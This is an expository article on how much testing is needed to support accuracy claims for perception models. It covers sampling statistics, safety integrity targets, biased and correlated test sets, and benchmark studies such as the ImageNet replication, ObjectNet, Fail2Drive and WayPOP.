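No theorem guarantees how accurately a model will label objects unlike its training data, so developers have to measure accuracy by testing. The number of trials needed to support a claimed accuracy is easy to calculate if testers draw the trials at random from the situations the system will face in use, and if the trials are independent of one another. Under those conditions, a few hundred trials can support a claim of 99% sensitivity, but showing that a system fails as rarely as aircraft are expected to would require more testing than anyone can do. Tests of perception systems seldom meet either condition, and then even a very large test may support only a weak claim.

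### Random, independent trials

Suppose testers send 100 guns through the airport scanner and it flags 99 of them. If n trials give a success rate of p̂, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 9,900 hits out of 10,000, the formula gives 98.8% to 99.2%. For 99 out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 101%, because it is an approximation that becomes inaccurate when there are very few misses. An exact calculation gives 94.6% to 99.97%, so a scanner with this result might still miss one gun in twenty.

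The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Population size hardly matters. A random sample of 10,000 bags gives nearly the same precision whether the airport handles a million bags a year or a billion.

When the scanner misses nothing, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is no help. Testers can instead calculate how bad a scanner could be and still pass. If it misses a share p of all guns, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

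n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three: n trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3/n. To claim a miss rate below 1%, testers need 300 guns and no misses. If they plan to allow one miss, they need about 474 guns.

A scanner that is better than its maker claims can still fail such a test. If it misses one gun in 200, half the claimed maximum, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300 guns, and if it misses one in 1,000, the chance is 74%. The maker therefore needs either a scanner much better than the claim or a longer test that allows some misses.

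### One failure in a hundred million hours

Engineers often specify the required reliability of a safety-related part as a safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from the international standard IEC 61508. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the highest failure rate that each level allows. The table lists these rates and the amount of failure-free testing that the rule of three would require for each.

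| Level | Failures allowed per use (parts used rarely) | Failure-free uses needed | Failures allowed per hour (parts in continuous use) | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ (34,000 years) |

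Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to cover the 300 million failure-free hours this limit requires, and by then the tested software would no longer be in use.

Such targets are not excessive. The target in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour from critical equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

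The targets limit system failures, which are much rarer than wrong labels. If a car's perception model processed ten images a second and every wrong label counted as a failure, a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would allow about three wrong labels in 10¹³ images. The best ImageNet classifiers that Goldman and Tsotsos cite were wrong on about one image in a hundred, even with five guesses per image. A car can tolerate most wrong labels, since many last a fraction of a second or concern something it was never going to hit, so the developer also needs evidence of how often a wrong label leads to a failure. That evidence has its own uncertainty.

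Testing whole cars on the road avoids this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such testing would take. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years.

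That is the minimum, since it assumes the cars kill nobody. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. If they were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles.

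Less serious events require fewer miles of testing because they happen more often. Police-reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so the comparison that takes 11 billion miles for deaths takes 65 million for crashes. Commercial robotaxi fleets have since driven more than that. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. A low crash rate is only indirect evidence about perception, because it also depends on the planning software, the brakes and other drivers' reactions.

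### When trials are not independent

A test car that makes 100 drives and stores 100 video frames from each returns with 10,000 frames. They are not 10,000 independent trials, because misses come in runs. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same drive. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 10,000 frames are worth about 200 independent ones. The true confidence interval is about seven times as wide as the one that a tester would calculate from 10,000 frames.

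Storing more frames from the same drives would hardly help. As m grows, the effective number approaches the number of drives divided by ρ, again 200. Taking one frame from each of 10,000 drives would give a far larger effective number, though drives are not fully independent either, because those in the same city share road markings, street lamps and weather. Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. With a correlation of 0.01 within each city, 100,000 frames from ten cities are equivalent to about 1,000 independent frames.

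The same arithmetic applies to an airport scanner tested with ten guns, each sent through thirty times. If the correlation between passes of the same gun is 0.5, the 300 passes provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. Detecting the gun on every pass would then support a miss rate below roughly one in seven, instead of the one in a hundred that 300 independent passes would support.

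Testers can estimate ρ from their own results if they record which drive or gun each trial came from. But they can't estimate it from a test without any failures, and the rule of three applies only to such tests. Kalra and Paddock treat every mile as independent, which would be too optimistic if, for example, one software flaw caused a cluster of crashes whenever it snowed.

### When the test images are not a random sample

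Developers take many of their test images from the web or film them on convenient days. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that testing on such images, however many there are, does not give a sound estimate of accuracy in use.

They treat all the images that a system might receive as a population of size N, from which n images enter the test set. Let R be 1 for images in the test set and 0 for the rest, and let p be 1 for images that the model labels correctly and 0 for the others. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy is

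MSE = E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × σ².

Here ρ is the correlation between R and p across the whole population (not the correlation between frames), E means the average over repeated samplings, and σ² is the variance of p. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and E[ρ²] equals 1/(N − 1). The formula then reduces to the familiar σ²/n, apart from a small correction. If developers tend to pick images that the model labels correctly, ρ is larger than chance alone would produce.

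Suppose someone picks a million test images from a population of a billion, and ρ is 0.01. The mean squared error is then 0.0001 × 1,000 × σ², or 0.1σ², the same as for ten random images. In Goldman and Tsotsos's example, a test set contains half the population and the squared correlation is 0.01, which gives the same error as 100 random images. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. They note that models do worse on images from other collections, and even on new images that researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, as evidence that image collections have this kind of bias.

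They conclude that no test set will ever be large enough. They calculate that, with 10²⁰ possible images, a developer would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to be confident of an accuracy figure to within five percentage points.

This is too strong, as the paper's own limit on ρ shows. When the test set is a small part of the population, E[ρ²] cannot exceed n/(N − n). For a million images out of a billion, this limits ρ to about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.01 looks small but is nearly a third of the maximum. If the model labels 90% of the population correctly, that correlation is a severe bias, because an image the model gets wrong is about twenty times less likely to enter the test set than one it gets right. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, the limit on ρ is about 0.000003, so the correlation of 0.1 used to get the figure of 5 × 10¹⁹ could not occur.

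The size of the error depends on how much the selection favours easy images. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 99%, and the images it gets wrong are half as likely as the others to enter the test set. The test will show about 99.5%, whether the population contains a billion images or 10²⁰. Goldman and Tsotsos are right that collecting more images in the same way will not remove this error. But the error here is only half a percentage point, and a developer could discover it with a moderately large random sample. For ordinary claims, their formula is a reason to measure and reduce bias.

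Their pessimism is justified for extreme claims. Suppose a small share u of the situations that arise in use are of a kind nobody photographed. The model may fail in all of them, so its true failure rate could be as high as u even if the test shows no failures. To claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, the developer would need grounds to believe u is below 10⁻⁸, which the test images cannot provide.

#### Correcting the bias

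When a test set's mix of conditions differs from the mix expected in use, the standard correction is to weight the accuracy in each condition by how often that condition will occur in use. Suppose a pedestrian detector labels 99% of daytime images and 95% of night images correctly. If 5% of the test images were taken at night, its accuracy on the test is 98.8%. If 30% of the driving will take place at night, its weighted accuracy is 97.8%.

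Goldman and Tsotsos object that weighting removes only the differences the developer thought of. Night images from the web may be better lit than those a car receives, and weighting leaves that bias in place. Weighting also cannot represent images that had no chance of entering the test set. The method needs reliable figures for how often each kind of image occurs in use, and these are seldom available.

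They allow one exception. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, this collection can serve as a random sample, and a test on it gives an accurate figure for that hospital. Applying the figure to other hospitals in the area also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution.

Many perception systems stay in one place and record everything they sense, so their operators can test them on random samples of their own data. An airport, for example, can get a sound estimate of specificity by having officers open bags picked at random from its own scans. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because few bags contain guns. If one bag in 10,000 holds a gun, a random sample would need about three million bags to include 300 guns, or four years' traffic in a lane that handles 2,000 bags a day. Testers therefore plant guns,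 and the estimate of sensitivity depends on which guns they choose and where they hide them.

Goldman and Tsotsos would prefer evaluators to examine how a model reaches its decisions, which might expose a model that recognises ships by the water around them. But they give no method for turning such an examination into a failure rate, which is how safety targets are expressed.

### The older argument about software

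The dispute over learned models repeats one from the early 1990s about ordinary software in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait to 114 years.

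Fixing faults during testing and extrapolating the trend does not shorten the test enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A repair may also introduce a new fault. This is a particular concern for neural networks, because retraining one to fix a mistake can change its labels on unrelated inputs.

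Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run ten inputs a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 months. For a model that reads medical scans, the supply of labelled scans limits testing, because each test needs a new scan with a correct label. This is true even though a computer can process in an hour what a hospital produces in months.

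Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure is one half, and the chance that it will run for a further million is about one in a thousand. Someone who is willing to test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million more without failure must believe before the test that the odds are already nearly even.

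Standards bodies have not resolved the conflict. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the highest level in one part, but states in another that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

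Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their work after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, which they had never set. They held that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect. Faster computers had since made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main doubts were now whether the test equipment was sound and whether testers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

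Both doubts are serious for perception. Simulators reproduce sensors imperfectly, as Hoss and colleagues observed of driving tests, and reference labels usually come from people, who can mislabel images. If one reference label in a thousand is wrong, the developer can recheck every image on which the model and the label disagree, but this won't reveal errors where both are wrong in the same way.

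### Getting more out of fewer tests

A developer who cannot verify a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ in one system might combine two systems whose failure rates can each be verified to 10⁻⁴. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10⁸. Verifying each sensor's failure rate takes only 30,000 failure-free trials.

The weak point in relying on redundant sensors is the assumption that they fail independently. In experiments with separately written versions of a program, redundancy helped, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to inputs that are hard for every version. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, and each of two sensors misses one in a hundred of those but no others. Each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000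 overall, but both miss the same person once in a million, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. Testers would need three million trials of the two sensors together to confirm even that rate.

Testers can also reduce the number of trials they need by choosing them more carefully. Engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system will receive its operational profile, and a test that follows this profile measures the failure rate users will experience. Testers can deliberately sample from a different distribution if they correct for it afterwards. For example, if low-confidence frames make up a tenth of the total and testers label equal numbers of low-confidence and other frames, each low-confidence frame should count one-ninth as much as each of the others. The estimate stays unbiased, and it becomes more precise if most mistakes occur in low-confidence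 frames. This method does not help with objects that the model mislabels with high confidence.

A third approach adds expert judgement to the test results. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the groundwork for conservative Bayesian inference. An expert makes one limited statement, such as that she is 90% sure the scanner misses fewer than one gun in 10,000. The analyst then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. Before any test, the remaining 10% might all be assigned to the possibility that the scanner misses every gun, so the chance that it misses the next one could be 10%. Detecting a thousand guns without a miss practically rules out that possibility, and the chance is then at most about 1.4 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, given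 the same thousand guns, would estimate that chance at one in 1,000.

Most of the improvement comes from the expert's 90%, so she needs good reasons for it. In other branches of engineering, experts usually point to a simple design and a close resemblance to products with a long record. A network with millions of parameters is not simple, and the record of an earlier version is weak evidence about a retrained one.

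Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a method specifically for learned classifiers. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input in use will fall there, and the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the model labels wrongly. The probability that the model mislabels the next input is then

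λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

Opᵢ, the expected share of inputs that fall in cell i, is estimated from recorded data, and λᵢ, the model's error rate within that cell, is estimated by generating many slightly altered inputs there. In the simplest example, each input was two numbers between 0 and 1, and there were 62,500 cells. The error rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by expected use. The weighted figure was higher because inputs were most common near the boundary between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

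Images have far too many cells for this, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to a short list of numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested only a sample of cells. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle recognising six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot recognising five traffic signs. On both, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images to make a model less sensitive to small changes. Adversarial training improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. On the wheeled robot, it reduced the detector's average precision, a common score for object detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that a loss that large can outweigh the gain.

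Estimating the operational profile requires no labels, so an airport could do it with a year of ordinary scans. But the method depends on seven assumptions, including that the recorded data represent future use, so the sampling problem that Goldman and Tsotsos describe remains.

Another assumption is more worrying for unseen objects. Most cells contain no labelled example, so Dong and colleagues treat the model's most frequent label in such a cell as correct. If the model labelled everything in a cell of grenades "bottle", the method would record no errors there. This may be one reason why the estimate of 0.49% in the simple example was well below the same model's 1.8% error on held-out test data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a model does worse than chance. They suggest paying people to label those cells, which would have to be identified first.

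## Experiments with new objects and scenes

Ordinary held-out images don't include new objects and scenes, so researchers have collected or built test sets that do. Accuracy fell in nearly all of these experiments. It fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on new photographs gathered in the same way as the old ones. In a simulated street blocked by a wall with a picture of a road on it, all the better driving models failed.

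### Repeating the recipe for a test set

The mildest change is a new set of images gathered in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made such sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two datasets that engineers had used to compare models for almost ten years.

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr that were uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They showed these in grids of 48 to crowd workers, who picked out the ones that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten images for each of the 1,000 classes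 so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| An older method on CIFAR-10 (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
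| AlexNet (2012) on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their new accuracy was close to a linear function of the old one. In percentages, the fitted lines were

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the random error is at most about one point. Later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, since the slopes are greater than 1. They should have gained less if the drop had a more worrying cause, which is that engineers had spent years keeping whatever changes raised the score on the old images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning might still have added about the same number of points to every model's drop, which their experiment could not detect.

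The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals. To check, they assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, preferring images that a larger share of workers had selected. In the first new set, where the average share was 0.73, accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. It was 3.2 points below in the set averaging 0.85 and 2.1 points above in the set averaging 0.93. The researchers had removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets, so the choice of which correctly labelled images to keep changed the measured accuracy by about 14 points.

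Recht and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why the ranking holds. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a correct label is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every old image has difficulty 0 and every new one has difficulty 0.5. Accuracy then drops from 84% to 69% for a classifier with skill 1, and from 98% to 93% for one with skill 2. The better classifier stays ahead and loses fewer points, but its error rate nearly triples, while the other's roughly doubles. The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model they tested also nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

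### The dispute over the drop

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to the way selection frequencies were matched. A selection frequency based on ten workers is only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Unlike most Flickr candidates, the original images had already been screened for quality, so a high score was more likely to be due to luck for a candidate than for an original image.

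They compare this to matching two piles of coins, one fair and one rigged to always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the few fair coins that landed heads each time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land tails half the time in later flips.

When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, respectively. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. This result supports the view that the new images were harder and explains how harder images were included.

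For trained people, the new images were about as hard as the originals. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five of the researchers studied the 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 images from each of the original and new sets. An answer counted as right if it matched anything in the picture, since a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a mug. Each person's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. Even a model trained on a billion Instagram photographs fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. The experiment used too few images to rule out a human loss of a point or two, but it would probably have detected one as large as the models'.

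In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) conclude that the drop in accuracy on the new images is largely an artefact of the scoring. They tested 315 models, including much newer ones, and found drops of 6 to 14 points when only the official label counted. When any valid label counted, the drops were 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. By their count, about 48% of the new images have several valid labels, against 16% of the originals, so scoring by a single label marks valid answers wrong more often on the new set.

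Their labels for the two sets came from separate annotation projects, which weakens the comparison. If the annotators of the new images accepted more labels, that alone would narrow the gap. Shankar and colleagues used the same annotators for both sets and, according to Anzaku and colleagues, found several valid labels on 34.4% of the new images and 30.0% of the originals. That difference is much too small to explain most of the drop. For many models, a loss of several points therefore seems real, though much smaller than the original figures suggested.

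### Household objects in odd positions

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove regularities that models can exploit, such as chairs nearly always standing upright in a room. The rebuilt ImageNet set, by contrast, was meant to resemble the old one. For *ObjectNet*, they paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and gave each person random instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to take the picture from. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

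On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, leading models from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The objects in ObjectNet were mostly centred and in full view, which should have made the task easier. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between scores on the two datasets remained large. Training models further on some of the ObjectNet images helped only a little.

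These results are now mainly of historical interest. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested labelled 83% of the original ImageNet images correctly. At least eight of the models that Anzaku and colleagues tested labelled 88.8% or more correctly, and even those predate 2025. A current model's score would also be harder to interpret, because the test images have been online for years and may be in its training data. To guard against this problem, Barbu and colleagues forbade training on their collection and put a red border one pixel wide around each image, so that anyone who finds it in a training set can recognise it as a test image.

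### Simulated roads that differ in one element

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in more than position and background, since different people took them in different places. In a simulator, researchers can repeat a scene and change only one thing. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a common simulator in driving research. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something absent from standard CARLA. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on one route and an animal crosses at the same place on the other.

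The table groups the 17 classes of unfamiliar elements by what the car should do. The last column shows the average relative fall in a score that combines driving quality with the share of routes completed successfully. It covers the four learned models that drove well on familiar routes.

| What the car should do | Unfamiliar element | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on as normal | Construction site beside the road; construction site in the opposite lane; picture of a child or a red light on a bus stop or advertisement; object that leaves enough room to pass; crowd on the pavement | 4% |
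| Slow down or stop | Partly covered stop sign; car that brakes without brake lights; ordinary car that takes the right of way; animal; pedestrian who steps out from behind an unfamiliar object | 7% |
| Steer around something | Parked car at an odd angle; construction site with parts missing or replaced; unfamiliar obstacle | 34% |
| Do something rare in training | Stop for a pedestrian while passing a construction site; follow people walking in the lane; wait at a fully blocked road; wait at a wall with a picture on it | 54% |

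All seven learned models did worse on the unfamiliar routes. On average, they succeeded on 63% of the familiar routes and 48% of the unfamiliar ones. A rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 97% and 95%, so the unfamiliar routes were passable.

#### What went wrong

Some of the errors were clearly errors of perception. Two models, HiP-AD and TransFuser++, were more likely to respond correctly to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer and zebras. HiP-AD often labelled such an animal a pedestrian and drew the bounding box around its legs. This label is scored as an error, but the car still brakes for the animal. Both models frequently mislabelled or missed pigs and crocodiles.

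When Gerstenecker and colleagues turned a parked car to face an unusual direction, the same two models often still predicted that it faced the usual way. TransFuser++ sometimes steered around the car despite this error. The models did far worse with unfamiliar obstacles in the lane. TransFuser++ uses lidar as well as a camera, and in one case the obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but the model predicted no bounding box there and drove into it.

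Other failures arose after perception. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in front of it but still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so it has no sensor data to misread, but its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, its score there fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, since it also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way.

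The wall reduced the scores of all four better models from around 100 to 0. In four out of five cases, the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. SimLingo, which uses one camera and can describe what it is doing in words, adjusted its planned path to fit the road in the picture. When people were walking in its lane, SimLingo hit them on 87% of the routes, and it often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

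The blocked-road and wall tests exaggerate the effect of novelty, because the matching familiar routes contain no obstacle. The car has to stop for a minute on the test route but only has to follow the road on the familiar one. The task stays much the same in the pairs that replace a pedestrian with an animal or turn a parked car, so those comparisons are better evidence about perception.

Newer models do better but still succeed less often on unfamiliar routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several of them. The best, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 95% of the familiar routes and 75% of the unfamiliar ones, so it failed five times as often when something unfamiliar appeared.

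Because CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that these figures apply to real cars. They argue that a model must at least cope with unfamiliar situations in the simulator before anyone can expect it to cope on the road. That is reasonable for models trained in CARLA, as most of these were, but a model trained on millions of kilometres of real driving might do badly in CARLA because its images are artificial and still recognise a real deer.

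### Unfamiliar objects in real footage

*WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this artificiality by adding digital objects to real recordings. The recordings come from the robotaxi company Waymo's cars, each with five cameras and a lidar. Mohan and colleagues chose about 670 three-dimensional models of objects outside the usual driving classes and placed them on roads, pavements and other ground. They rendered each object from every camera's position, matched the lighting to the recording, and changed the lidar readings to include the object. The test set has 21,300 images, which show an average of about two and a half inserted objects each.

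A perception system must outline everything in each image and label it as one of 22 known classes or as "unknown". In the full version of the test, it must also keep each object's identity consistent over time and across all five cameras.

The main score for single images, panoptic quality, is the product of two numbers. One is the average overlap between the system's outlines and the true ones, for objects it found. The other is

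TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN),

where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false finds and FN the number missed. The best method for unknown objects, PoDS, scored 79.8% on overlap and 43.4% on finding, for a panoptic quality of 34.6%. Its panoptic quality for known classes was 45.1%. If its false finds and misses were about equally common, a finding score of 43.4% would mean that it missed more than half of the inserted objects. The objects it did find, it outlined well.

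Three of the four methods designed to detect unknown objects were trained on scenes with foreign objects pasted in, and they scored 27.5 to 34.6%. The fourth, trained without such examples, scored 9.3%. The methods also differ in other ways, but this result fits the earlier evidence that training on examples of foreign objects helps.

Mohan and colleagues also tested five models that search an image for whatever a user names. The researchers gave the models the names of the known classes and general terms such as "debris" and "road hazard". Four of the models scored 1% or less on unknown objects. The fifth, ODISE, scored 30.9%, but its score varied substantially with the choice of words.

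Following objects over time was also difficult. Even when Mohan and colleagues gave the tracking program perfect outlines and classes, it scored only 61.6 out of 100 for keeping the identities of unknown objects consistent, and 43.5 for known ones. The unknown objects probably scored higher because none of them moved. WayPOP therefore doesn't test unknown objects that move, such as a runaway wheel or a loose horse. Some inserted objects also have imperfect shadows or edges, which could make them easier or harder to detect than real ones.

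### Predicting an average and predicting a miss

Ordinary test accuracy predicts average performance on new photographs quite well, once someone has measured a few models on them. For example, the line fitted to ImageNet results predicts that the network ResNet-152 will score 66.7% on the new images, and Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. But the line has to be fitted again for each new set of images. Nobody could have calculated the 11-point drop from the original scores alone, because it depended on how hard the new images were.

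On the driving routes, the relationship between performance on familiar and unfamiliar routes was weaker. SimLingo and TransFuser++ had nearly the same success rate on familiar routes (79.3% and 78.5%), but scored 55.0% and 61.1% on unfamiliar ones. HiP-AD was well behind SimLingo on familiar routes but slightly ahead on unfamiliar ones.

An average score does not show which objects a model will fail on. An engineer could not have learned from any overall score that PlanT 2.0 depended on cones, or that TransFuser++ would fail completely at a construction site without its warning sign. Confidence scores do not reliably reveal unfamiliar objects either, so some researchers train a second model that runs alongside the first and predicts its misses.

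Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built such a monitor for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without labels. The researchers trained the monitor on about 58,000 photographs of people from the COCO dataset. They marked each photograph unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it and safe otherwise. The monitor learned to make the two sets of features agree on safe photographs and disagree on unsafe ones. In use, it rejects an image if the agreement is too low.

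The threshold was set so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe images. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the COCO test photographs without the monitor, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

The monitor only rejects images and does not find the people the detector missed. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images it rejected, but their figures imply that those images contained at least two-thirds of the missed people. Out of every 100 people, the detector found about 64 and missed 36. Even if all 64 were in accepted images, the 15.5% miss rate there would mean only about 12 misses, so the other 24 must have been in rejected images.

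The monitor lost most of this ability on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same threshold to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. The average share of people found across the six kinds rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. In the bad-weather photographs, the kind most relevant to driving, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The same calculation shows only that the monitor caught at least about a fifth of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which contradicts its results.

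The AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 0.93 on ordinary COCO photographs and 0.80 on unfamiliar kinds of images. Individual misses are therefore partly predictable, but less so on unfamiliar images, where a warning would be most useful. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to the ordinary photographs, because Zimmermann and colleagues did not reset the threshold for the other images.

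Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high for a car. At ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average when the detector has missed nobody. A car could respond only to several alarms in a row, but it would then react later to real misses. Running DINO alongside the detector also adds a delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

Standard out-of-distribution detectors barely helped on ordinary photographs. With three of them as the monitor, the monitored detector found 65.1 to 65.5% of the people in accepted images, compared with 64.3% without any monitor. The new monitor had an advantage because it had learned from both safe and unsafe images, while the standard methods had learned only from safe ones. But the result also reflects that detectors don't always fail on unfamiliar images or succeed on familiar ones. A detector can miss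 a half-hidden person in an ordinary street and find one in a strange setting. On sketches and handmade figures, where the unfamiliar style caused many of the misses, some of the standard methods did better than the new monitor.

### How often unfamiliar objects occur

None of these experiments measures how often a real system encounters something unfamiliar. Gerstenecker and colleagues put an unfamiliar element in half of the Fail2Drive routes, and WayPOP has about twelve inserted objects in each short clip. A practical test needs such high rates, but they are unrelated to the rates on a real road.

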